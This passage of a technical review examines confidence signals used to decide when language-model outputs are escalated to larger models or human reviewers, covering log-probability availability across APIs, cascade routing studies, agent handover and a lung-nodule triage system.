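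The post also cites a section 6.2, on calibration, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), but section 6 of the card is the acknowledgements and has no subsections. The sentence that the post quotes doesn't appear in the card's discussions of hallucination and overreliance. The card's conclusion lists calibration among the topics that need more research. GPT-4's calibration did drop after post-training, but the evidence for this is in the accompanying technical report. That evidence concerns multiple-choice answers from an earlier model, so it makes Variance's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

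A better test would compare GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini, on the same labelled items. This would reduce the difference in model size, but it still couldn't isolate the effect of post-training from other changes between the two generations. There is little time left to run it, because OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for all four models.

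Variance's account is therefore good evidence that a threshold can work for one model and fail for its replacement, but it is weak evidence about why.

### Which commercial models still return log probabilities

Many newer models don't return log probabilities, so an operator can lose the signal before measuring it. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support them. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log probability settings from any request with a reasoning effort other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they always reason and never return log probabilities.

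The table summarises the position in late 2026. The GPT-5.1 row comes from a developer's test, and the others from the companies' documentation.

| Model | Log probabilities of the answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| GPT-5.1 | Available with reasoning off, but missing when the answer had to follow a JSON schema |
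| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | Available until the models shut down in January 2027 |
| Claude models, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface | Request ignored |

An operator using the middle group of GPT-6 models has to choose between reasoning and a token-probability score. This may be acceptable in a cascade where GPT-6 Luna answers without reasoning and passes its doubtful cases to GPT-6 Astra. The operator needs no score from Astra if Astra always gives the final answer. If a person is supposed to review Astra's doubtful answers, the operator needs another signal to identify them.

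Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets developers send requests written for OpenAI's models to Claude. It ignores both log probability settings, and it ignores most unsupported settings without returning an error. A developer who switches a pipeline to Claude this way would get normal-looking answers without log probabilities. Anthropic intends the interface mainly for testing and recommends its own API for full features.

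An explicit error is easier to notice. Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for log probabilities through a similar interface. That model is older, so the report is weak evidence about Google's current ones.

Developers had already run into these limits with the GPT-5 models. In an OpenAI forum thread titled *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer had to drop log probabilities after moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, and asked for another way to score confidence.

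Another developer, like Variance, wanted to use log probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, the developer sent GPT-5.1 the same short prompt twice with reasoning off, first asking for a plain reply and then for one that followed a JSON schema, a fixed format that software can easily read. The plain reply came with nine log probabilities, but the schema reply came with an empty list. GPT-4.1 returned the probabilities even with a schema. A moderation system often needs such a format for its true-or-false field, so the operator could lose the score meant to check that field.

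In a third thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers could get the chosen token's probability, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The error later stopped on GPT-5.4 but continued on GPT-5.4-mini. Alternatives hardly matter for a true-or-false field, where the other option has whatever probability is left. They matter more with ten possible labels, because the margin between the top two can vary widely. If the chosen label has a probability of 0.5, the runner-up could have almost 0.5 or less than 0.06.

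### A classifier that depends on another model's embeddings

Some systems decide which cases to defer using the confidence of a small classifier trained on the language model's embeddings, rather than the language model's own confidence. *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied how such a classifier might fail when the underlying model changes.

The experiments used 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, to train a logistic regression classifier to recognise toxicity from a Qwen model's embeddings. The classifier then stayed fixed while the embeddings were distorted by increasing amounts. None of the experiments used an actual model update.

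Without distortion, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. At a noise level of 0.028, AUROC fell to about 0.50 and accuracy to 51.7 percent, no better than chance on a balanced set. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 for 72 percent of the wrong labels.

A system that released every label with confidence above 0.8 would therefore release wrong labels on about 35 percent of all comments. (Sahoo and colleagues report 38.4 percent, which doesn't match their other figures.) A dashboard that tracked only average confidence would show a modest decline even though the classifier was guessing.

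The size of the distortion is the main problem with this experiment. Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as a change of 2 percent, or about one degree of rotation. But in their formula for random noise, 0.02 is the standard deviation in each of 896 dimensions. The total length of the noise is then about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6,

compared with 1 for the embedding itself. This rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees. At a level of 0.01, which is about 17 degrees, AUROC dropped by less than 5 percent, so the classifier tolerated a fairly large distortion before it failed.

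Sahoo and colleagues also tested a fixed shift, which adds the same vector to every embedding. This should change all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact. They report that AUROC fell to about chance here too, which their formula doesn't explain.

A real update could change embeddings less than this noise does, or rearrange them completely. The study lists the size of changes from production updates as unknown. It shows how a classifier can stay confident after its inputs change, but not how often updates cause that.

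Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate. In the base model, 12.3 percent of comments were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their own, compared with 18.7 percent in the instruct model. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups separate, was 19 percent lower in the instruct model. However, the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the instruct model had 4 billion, so either size or tuning could be responsible. Comparing the base and instruct versions of one model would settle this.

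### Testing the signal before an upgrade

Both cases are reasons to measure the confidence signal again before a new model takes over. This requires examples with known answers, including some the model gets right and some it gets wrong.

**The set should come from ordinary traffic.** A collection of the old model's mistakes favours the new model, which will get some of them right because it makes different mistakes. It also leaves out cases that only the new model gets wrong. A random sample avoids both problems but needs to be large. If 4 percent of outputs are wrong, an operator needs about 1,250 cases to expect 50 errors. The operator can add known difficult cases but should report their results separately.

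Both models should be run on the same content, using the prompt, output format and reasoning setting planned for production, since any of these can change or remove the score. People then have to judge each model's outputs, because the new model may be wrong where the old one was right. The old model's outputs and scores are worth saving, because nobody can generate them again once the provider shuts the model down.

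**Comparing the histograms** needs no labels and would have revealed Variance's problem immediately. Plotting log(p / (1 − p)) works better than plotting p because it spreads out values near 1. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 would fall into the same bar on an ordinary histogram, but they become 6.9 and 9.2 on this scale. A change in the histogram doesn't prove that the signal is worse, since a more accurate model should also be more confident.

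**Comparing AUROC** lets the operator tell a shifted score from a flat one. With 150 right outputs and 50 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.06, so the operator can detect a collapse to 0.50 but not a fall to 0.77. For a strict threshold, the operator also needs to check the error rate at the top of the ranking.

Operators can compare the two models' deferral rates and selective risk at the old threshold. Suppose a system reports 1,000 violations, 100 of them spurious. With the old model, it sends 190 to review and acts on the rest, including 10 spurious ones. If the new model scores everything near 1, the system sends nothing to review and acts on all 100 spurious violations. At the earlier prices of 4 units for a review and 100 for an error, the cost rises from 1,760 to 10,000. An operator who looked only at the deferral rate would see the 190 fewer reviews as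 a saving.

If AUROC is about the same as before the upgrade, the operator only needs a new threshold. If it has fallen sharply, the operator needs a different signal and, until one is available, has to keep the old model or review everything.

The system should store the threshold with the model version and settings it was chosen for, and refuse to use it with any others. It also needs a rule for missing scores. Sending those cases to review is safe but expensive, while treating a missing score as full confidence would release them all.

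A model's name doesn't always identify its version. OpenAI periodically changes the model behind the name "chat-latest". On 25 September 2026, it also fixed an image-processing bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without renaming them, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI's reference page describes a "system fingerprint" in each response that developers can use to monitor changes on OpenAI's side. An operator can record the fingerprint and rerun the test when it changes, but should also repeat the test on a schedule, in case the provider's system or the incoming cases change without notice.

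## Small models that pass hard questions to larger ones

A cascade needs more from its confidence signal than a review queue does, because it escalates to another model, which may fail on the same questions, and because it has to save enough computation to offset the small model's attempts. A score can therefore be good at finding the small model's errors and still be a poor basis for deciding which questions to escalate.

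A two-model cascade works in four steps:

1. The small model answers the question.
2. The system reduces the answer's token probabilities, or several sampled answers, to one score.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the system releases the answer.
4. If not, the large model answers the question from scratch, and its answer is final.

If a small-model answer costs 1 unit, a large-model answer costs γ units, and the system escalates a share r of the questions, the average cost per question is 1 + rγ units. The operator usually sets the threshold using questions that both models have already answered, to meet either a budget or a target accuracy.

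### Turning many token probabilities into one score

A one-word label has one important probability, but a longer answer has one for every token. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of combining these into a confidence score: the sum of the log-probabilities, their mean, and a quantile, such as the value for the least likely token. These scores can rank the same answers differently.

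| Answer | Sum of logs | Mean, as a probability | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 tokens at 0.90 | −0.32 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: 19 tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.30 | −1.39 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| C: 40 tokens at 0.98 | −0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The sum penalises length, so it escalates C before A even though C's tokens are all more probable than A's. The mean overcorrects and escalates A before B, because B's 19 easy tokens outweigh the doubtful name. The minimum detects the name, but in a long answer it can also pick up unusual wording that has nothing to do with correctness.

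Gupta and colleagues tested these scores in a cascade of two FLAN-T5 models and compared the answer quality, averaged over all escalation rates, with that of random escalation. On TriviaQA, the sum was 13.1 percent worse than random and the mean 3.6 percent better. On the Swahili questions in TyDiQA, the sum was 9.7 percent better and the mean 5.2 percent worse. No single quantile worked well on every dataset. A small network that combined the quantiles with the sum and mean was more consistent, and beat random escalation by 15.5 percent on TriviaQA. It was trained to identify questions that the large model got right and the small one got wrong, so it learned to predict whether escalation would help, not just whether the small model had failed.

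### When the small model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when that difference matters. Let p₁ be the small model's chance of being right on a question and p₂ the large model's. As in the earlier cost example, the best rule escalates when

p₂ − p₁ > c,

where c is the cost of calling the large model, expressed in accuracy. A confidence threshold uses only p₁. It achieves the same trade-off between accuracy and escalation rate if sorting the questions by p₁ puts them in the same order as sorting them by p₁ − p₂. This holds, for example, when the large model is equally likely to be right on every question.

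It fails in a case like this one:

| Type of question | Small model right | Large model right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Several steps of reasoning | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Obscure fact | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

A confidence threshold escalates the obscure facts first, although the reasoning questions gain seven times as much from escalation. Perfect calibration would not help, because these confidence levels are already correct. Jitkrittum and colleagues write that a threshold is likely to escalate the wrong questions when the large model specialises in some kinds of question, when the labels are so noisy that neither model can match them, or when incoming questions differ from the training data.

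Comparing the two models' confidence would solve the ordering problem, but it would require running the large model on every question. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) studied such a comparison with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and found that temperature scaling, a calibration method, consistently improved the choice between them. Calibration can help here because rescaling the two models' scores by different amounts can change how questions rank by the difference between those scores.

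### Errors that the large model can fix

At the network company Cisco, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, measured both targets on the same questions. They gave 250 GSM8K problems to Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Scaled up to 1,000 problems, the results were:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
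| Small model right | 284 | 88 |
| Small model wrong | 200 | 428 |

A perfect detector of the small model's errors would escalate 628 problems, of which the large model would fix 200. A perfect detector of fixable errors would escalate only those 200 and reach the same accuracy, 57.2 percent, with less than a third as many calls to the large model.

Semantic entropy over ten samples from the small model had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting the small model's errors, but 0.734 for predicting fixable errors, which the small model makes and the larger one doesn't. It did worse on fixable errors because the small model's samples disagree just as much when both models fail as when only the small one does. Average token log-probability had an AUROC of about 0.65 for both.

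The entropy score still routed problems well. Escalating 56 percent of the problems gave 52.8 percent accuracy, compared with 43.5 percent for random escalation at the same rate and 48.4 percent for the large model alone. The cascade beat the large model partly because it kept some of the small model's answers to problems the large model would have got wrong. But the small model's answer was a majority vote over ten samples, while the large model answered once. The large model's score is also low compared with the 56 percent of GSM8K problems that Karouzos and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model solved, possibly because a 256-token limit cut off some solutions. The cascade would be less likely to beat a stronger large model.

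Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula that connects the two models' results. Averaged over all escalation rates, the accuracy gained over random escalation is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's score predicts its own correctness, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score predicts the large model's correctness. The second term is subtracted because a score that mostly reflects general difficulty causes the system to escalate questions that the large model will also get wrong.

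On GSM8K, AUROC₂ is 0.639, and the formula gives an average gain of 0.087 − 0.035 = 0.052, or about 5 points. The published routing results show nearly the same gain.

Bouchard tested nine scores on five question sets with a pool of eight models. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

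Training a predictor on the difference between the models, instead of on the small model's correctness, helped more for a predictor that read the text of the question and answer than for one that used token probabilities. On programming problems, the change raised the gain from 4.65 to 7.32 points with text, but only from 5.98 to 6.48 with token probabilities. Token probabilities probably contain little information about whether another model will answer correctly.

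### A counting rule that matched semantic entropy

Pishehvar and colleagues had first tested semantic entropy on 96 synthetic arithmetic problems. In two runs, it detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867, about as well as on GSM8K. But multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. This product can be calculated from the question without running a model, so semantic entropy had no consistent advantage despite requiring ten samples per problem.

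The number of calculation steps in the reference solution, a similar measure of difficulty, scored only 0.649 on GSM8K. Semantic entropy therefore captured something about GSM8K problems beyond their number of steps. The length of the small model's answer would be another useful comparison, since it predicted errors well in Liu's GSM8K tests and requires one answer instead of ten.

On the synthetic problems, average token confidence had AUROCs of 0.431 and 0.433 for the small model's errors, below the chance level of 0.5. Each figure is compatible with chance, but the score was also below 0.5 in both runs on fixable errors. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that harder problems lead to longer worked solutions, which contain more predictable connecting words and so have a higher average probability. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the earlier table, where averaging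 obscured the doubtful name.

The synthetic problems also left little room to improve on the large model, which solved 65.6 percent alone, while a perfect router would have solved 67.7 percent. Bouchard's formula gives an average gain of about 3 points over random escalation in the first run, compared with 5 on GSM8K, although the AUROCs for the small model's errors were similar.

PopQA's questions about obscure facts were less suited to a cascade. In a small preliminary test, both models failed on 72 percent of the questions. Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that answering these questions required searching for the missing facts rather than using a larger model.

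### Agents that need help and agents beyond help

When an agent is likely to fail, a stronger model may still be able to rescue the task, or the agent may have already made success impossible. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these cases by returning an agent to the same point in a task and recording what happened if it continued, handed over to an expert or quit. Most of the tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

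When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46 percent of cases and quitting was best in 48 percent. The two kinds of case were mixed across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating a confidence score reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions.

Changing what the predictor was trained to predict had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues kept the inputs, model type and threshold search the same, but trained the predictor to estimate the value of handing over instead of whether the agent failed. Average regret, the difference in value between the best choice and the system's choice, fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

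These comparisons used an idealised expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, the receiver was GPT-5.4:

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Predict the value of each choice | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The better rule also decided when to quit, and the experiment doesn't separate the improvement due to quitting from that due to better handovers. The gains were small on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. In both cases, the intervention was only to have the same model check its answer. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer instead, the reduction in regret grew from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. The weak intervention therefore seems to have limited the gain on GSM8K, while on HotpotQA the failure score may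 already have been good enough for deciding when to intervene.

### How expensive the large model must be

Sampling changes the economics of a cascade because the system pays for every sample before it decides anything. With k samples per question, the cascade costs k + rγ and the large model alone costs γ. The cascade is cheaper only if

k + rγ < γ, that is, when γ > k/(1 − r).

If the small model samples ten answers per question and escalates 30 percent of questions, the system is cheaper than using the large model alone only when the large model costs more than 10/0.7 ≈ 14.3 times as much per answer as the small one. The table gives this threshold for other settings.

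| Samples per question | 10% escalated | 30% escalated | 56% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 22.7 |

Pishehvar and colleagues estimated from parameter counts that each call to their large model took 12 times as much compute as a call to the small one. When the cascade drew ten samples from the small model for each question and escalated 56 percent of questions, it used as much compute per question as 16.7 small-model calls, 39 percent more than always calling the large model.

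Five samples were enough to reverse this result. The AUROC for predicting the small model's errors was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. A five-sample cascade that combined entropy with token confidence cost 9.8 units and was right 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 12 units and 48.4 percent for the large model. Serving costs also depend on hardware and on how the operator groups requests, so a margin this small needs to be measured on the actual system.

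Looking up results for similar past questions avoids sampling. In Pishehvar and colleagues' test, this method cost 6.8 units per question but predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.607. A router that chooses before the small model answers also avoids generating that model's answers to escalated questions, but reinforcement learning can reverse the confidence score the router would use.

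A cascade can also compare single answers from different small models instead of repeated samples from one. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) tested a cascade that escalated to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when three smaller models gave answers with different meanings. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension set, the cascade scored 84.3 percent with 40 percent of the large model's computation, while the large model scored 82.7 percent. On TriviaQA, it scored 75.0 percent with the same share of computation, compared with 77.6 percent for a cascade based on one model's token probabilities.

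### Small models with nearly every token above 0.999

Token probabilities are the escalation signal that takes the least computation, but they are useless if they hardly vary. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested four models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The models mostly replied with a few tokens, each with a probability above 0.999, whether the answer was right or wrong. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and question set. (Some small models appear in several pairs, so only 20 of the combinations are distinct.) Because entropy varied so little, the method for setting the threshold put it at about zero.

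Mudgal found more variation among five sampled answers. Escalating on semantic entropy raised accuracy by an average of 26 points when a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model passed questions to Phi-3.5-mini, but by only 3 points when it passed them to the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The signal was the same in both cases, so the difference came from which errors the larger model could correct. With Gemma 3 1B as the small model, the samples nearly always agreed, and escalation did not raise accuracy. Pishehvar and colleagues got a strong signal from a Gemma model of the same size on GSM8K, which suggests that worked solutions leave more room for disagreement than one-letter answers.

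The evidence for saturation is weaker than the figures suggest. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions. Some accuracies were far below chance, including 0 percent on WinoGrande's two-choice questions, which points to a problem with the answer format or grading. In one example, a model answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, yet its five samples were D, A, B, D and C. Those samples would be very unlikely if D really had a probability above 0.999. Five samples used about 640 tokens, so they were probably much longer than the single answers, and the two signals may describe different kinds of output.

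Stated confidence can also saturate. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades that scored students' work. A cascade of Claude models agreed with human graders as closely as the large model alone did, at 76 percent lower cost. Gemini Lite's confidence ratings barely varied, so its cascade couldn't use them to choose which cases to escalate, and it lost accuracy.

Tied scores also prevent operators from controlling how many answers are escalated. If 90 percent of answers share the top score, a threshold can escalate either at most 10 percent of answers or all of them, so an operator can't use one to escalate 20 percent. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that ties caused a three-model cascade to miss its target escalation rates.

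### Token margins on a production workload

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) describes a small model whose token scores did vary. The model is part of a system that extracts details such as camera, lens and aperture from searches in a photo management product. Two instruction-tuned models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, processed 75,000 labelled queries. The score was the margin between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the output.

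Kotte converted the margins into error probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the error rates observed in labelled cases. Kotte reports that ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.03 on the calibration data. An isotonic fit should have an ECE close to zero on that data by construction, so these figures are a poor guide to performance on new queries.

Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores but can't reorder them, so it works only when the margins already separate right answers from wrong ones. The contrast with Mudgal's models therefore isn't evidence that recalibration can make a saturated score useful. Camera and lens names probably gave the model more plausible alternatives than a single letter did.

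For the same reason, recalibration can't explain much of UCCI's advantage over thresholds on the raw margin. With thresholds set on labelled queries to reach the same accuracy, the two methods should escalate nearly the same queries. Kotte reports a cost of 2.08 for UCCI and 2.18 for a raw-margin baseline. Rounding in the published accuracy could explain the gap.

UCCI did meet one of Jitkrittum and colleagues' conditions. The large model's F1, a score that balances missed details against spurious ones, was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 overall. The large model's chance of being right hardly depended on the small model's confidence, so UCCI lost little by ignoring that chance when deciding which queries to escalate.

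Kotte reports that the cascade cost 31 percent less than the large model alone at an F1 of 0.91. This leaves out the small model's cost on escalated queries, although the system can't compute a margin without running it. The published costs imply that the system escalated about 53 percent of queries. With a large model that costs 3.02 times as much as the small one, the full cost is

1 + 0.53 × 3.02 ≈ 2.6,

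a saving of about 13 percent. Sending each query to one model at random would reach roughly the same F1 for about 2.5 units, because it never pays for both. The cascade would do better with a more expensive large model. At a cost ratio of 10, it would save about 37 percent, and random assignment about 23 percent.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report that *RouteNLP*, a customer service system that used a similar token score, reduced costs by 58 percent. It ran for eight weeks on about 5,000 queries a day. They set each threshold so that about 95 percent of a model's acceptable answers would pass. This limits unnecessary escalations, but it doesn't by itself limit how many bad answers pass. If the scores stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones, about 95 percent of the bad answers could pass too. In benchmark tests, bad answers passed in 4.2 percent of cases, within the 5 percent target,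 but this rose to 8.1 percent when the subject area changed.

### The missing comparison with base models

Gupta and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that RLHF had made GPT-4 less calibrated, but left open how this affects cascades. None of the cascade studies tests this by running the same cascade with a base model and its post-trained version.

| Study | Models that answered first | Base and post-trained versions compared? |
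|---|---|---|
| Jitkrittum and colleagues | Classifiers | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | FLAN-T5, instruction-tuned | No |
| Pishehvar and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 | No |
| Bouchard | Several from a pool of eight, including Llama 3.1 8B | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 instruct models | No |
| Soiffer and colleagues | Several families, including Qwen2.5 and FLAN-T5 | No |
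| Mudgal | Four small models, versions not specified | No |
| Kotte | 4-billion-parameter instruct model | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Fine-tuned DistilBERT, Mistral-7B-Instruct and others | No |

The link between post-training and failed escalation is an inference. Mudgal attributes the saturated probabilities to small models' habit of giving short, decisive answers. Post-training could encourage that habit, but so could the question format.

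Huang and colleagues' results show how large the effect might be. At a threshold of 0.95, the base version of Mistral-7B would answer 11 percent of their questions itself, and the instruct version would answer 25 percent. If the large model cost ten times as much, switching to the instruct version would reduce the average cost from 9.9 to 8.5 units, but the cascade would release 14 times as many wrong answers. The loss in accuracy would depend on how many of the extra errors the large model would have fixed, which nobody measured.

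Some studies compare kinds of post-training, which is closer to a direct test. *The Illusion of Certainty* trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with two distillation methods. One version stated a confidence of 1.0 but failed nearly half the time. The other was right about 58 percent of the time and stated an average confidence of about 0.3. That average is too low, but a threshold could still be useful if right answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. The paper proposes using the second version in cascades but doesn't test it in one.

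Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested routing in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They started with Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, and found that fewer than 5 percent of its stated confidence levels were below 0.5. Reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration lowered ECE but didn't improve AUROC, because the model rarely gave low ratings and so was rarely rewarded for them. Fine-tuning it first to use the whole confidence range improved both measures across five reinforcement learning methods, and also improved routing. This is good evidence that how a model is trained affects how well its stated confidence works for routing. It doesn't show what the original post-training removed, or whether token probabilities would respond in the same way.

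A direct test would pair a base model and its instruct version with the same large model and compare the two cascades using the same questions, answer format and escalation rate. Recording the large model's answer to every question would show how many of the errors the small models made but did not escalate could have been fixed by the large model.

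## Clinical triage that sends uncertain cases to people

The people who review a clinic's uncertain cases can handle only so many a day, and the model's involvement may change how they decide. Both affect what the clinic loses when the model's confidence signal gets worse.

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system for lung nodules, which are small, mostly benign growths that often show up on CT scans. A general language model classified 76.5 percent of the nodules as benign or malignant and passed the rest to a specialist image model. No person took part in the test, but according to the paper, a clinical version must be able to send cases back to a human reader.

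### From a stated probability to a deferral

The language model never sees the scan. A fixed template turns ratings of eight features, such as how sharp the nodule's edge is, into a sentence that also gives its diameter and location. The model reads the sentence and states a probability s that the nodule is malignant. The system then corrects this number with Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method:

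p = σ(A × log(s / (1 − s)) + B).

Islam and colleagues fitted A and B on labelled nodules outside the test set. The system keeps the model's answer if p is at most 0.22 (benign) or at least 0.78 (malignant), and uses the specialist model's answer for the cases in between.

The test used 955 nodules from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest scans. Radiologists had rated 528 of them as malignant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best among the five general models. AUC here measures how well the probability separates malignant nodules from benign ones, not right answers from wrong ones.

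| System | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone | 83.0% | 0.844 | 0.907 |
| Specialist model alone | 85.1% | 0.864 | 0.933 |
| ConfTriage | 86.9% | 0.882 | 0.920 |

The combined system made about 17 fewer errors than the specialist alone, and even this small gain may be slightly overstated. Islam and colleagues say in one place that they chose the threshold on calibration cases, and in another that they chose it on the pooled test predictions. The second method would favour the system.

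Recalibration reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.085 to 0.042 and, with the same cut-offs, raised the share of nodules the language model classified without deferring from 65.5 to 76.5 percent. The increase is surprising because Islam and colleagues describe the original probabilities as overconfident, and correcting ordinary overconfidence moves probabilities towards 0.5, which leads to more deferrals. The model may instead have overstated the chance of malignancy in general. Lowering a stated probability from 0.30 to 0.15, for example, would turn a deferral into a confident "benign".

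### Why the system still needs a human reader

The published accuracy and F1 imply that ConfTriage called about 60 of the 528 malignant nodules benign, a sensitivity of roughly 88 percent. The paper's own advice to developers is to choose a threshold that keeps sensitivity at 95 percent or more. (It also derives a guaranteed limit on the error rate, but in the worst test fold that limit is 25.6 percent.)

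Islam and colleagues caution that the labels are radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results, and that nobody has tested the system on new patients in a working clinic. They also warn that a language model's explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

The study also excluded every nodule with a middling malignancy rating because its label was ambiguous, which made the task easier. A clinic can't exclude patients with such nodules, and theirs are the cases a triage system most needs to recognise as uncertain.

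The 76.5 percent also overstates how much work the system could save. The system avoids running an image model on most nodules, but a radiologist still has to rate each nodule's features before the language model can read about them.

A mistake in that description might go unnoticed. In one test, Islam and colleagues replaced the feature ratings with their opposites, so that a smooth nodule became a spiky one. A model that relied mainly on those ratings should have ranked the nodules in nearly the reverse order, with an AUC well below 0.5. Gemini's AUC fell only from 0.909 to 0.820, and Mistral-Large's from 0.907 to 0.870. The models may have relied heavily on the diameter, which has no opposite. AUC also doesn't measure whether a model becomes less confident when a description makes no sense, as a safe triage system should.

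A clinic using ConfTriage could send a nodule to a radiologist when both models are uncertain, provided the radiologist has time. In the tested system, the specialist model answers every case it receives, even though it estimates its own uncertainty. In earlier work, its accuracy was 95.6 percent on the 55 percent of cases it was most certain about.

### Two hundred reviews a day

Suppose a clinic's model handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 100 wrong, and the staff can review 200. Reviewing 200 cases at random would catch about 20 errors. If 60 of the errors are among the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores, reviewing those cases instead would catch up to 60. The table includes the costs, using the earlier figures of 4 units per review and 100 per error and assuming that reviewers correct every error they see.

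| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 least confident | 60 | 40 | 4,800 |
| 200 at random | 20 | 80 | 8,800 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

The score doesn't have to be excellent to achieve this. If it only divided the cases into those two groups, without ranking them within each group, its AUROC would be 0.72. Without the score, the clinic would have to review 600 randomly chosen cases a day, three times its capacity, to catch as many errors.

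If the score saturates, the clinic gets the results in one of the lower rows. A system that sends the 200 lowest-scoring cases to review ends up choosing them at random, and one that defers only cases below a fixed threshold may send none.

Rescaling the confidence scores without reordering them leaves the same 200 cases at the bottom of the ranking, but it can change how many fall below a fixed threshold. At ConfTriage's deferral rates, 1,000 cases would produce about 235 deferrals with the recalibrated probabilities and 345 with the original ones. Both numbers exceed the clinic's capacity, so the clinic would still need a rule for which deferred cases to review first.

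The clinic can check whether the confidence score still identifies likely errors by reviewing some of the cases the system would have released. At 20 a day, a tenth of its review capacity, it would check 400 released cases in 20 working days. About 20 of them should be wrong if the score still works, and about 40 if selection has become random, which is a large enough difference to detect.

### Clinicians told that the model abstained

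The figure of 60 assumes that a reviewer corrects every error the system passes on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how clinicians respond. They gave nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to each of 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. The clinicians decided whether each patient needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these.

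Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model, which gave each of the three diagnoses a score from 0 to 100. One group saw every score. For the other group, the system replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to identify wrong predictions. To imitate an imperfect filter, they also withheld some correct ones, which made up about 11 percent of all withheld predictions. The results below cover the decisions where the system would withhold its prediction.

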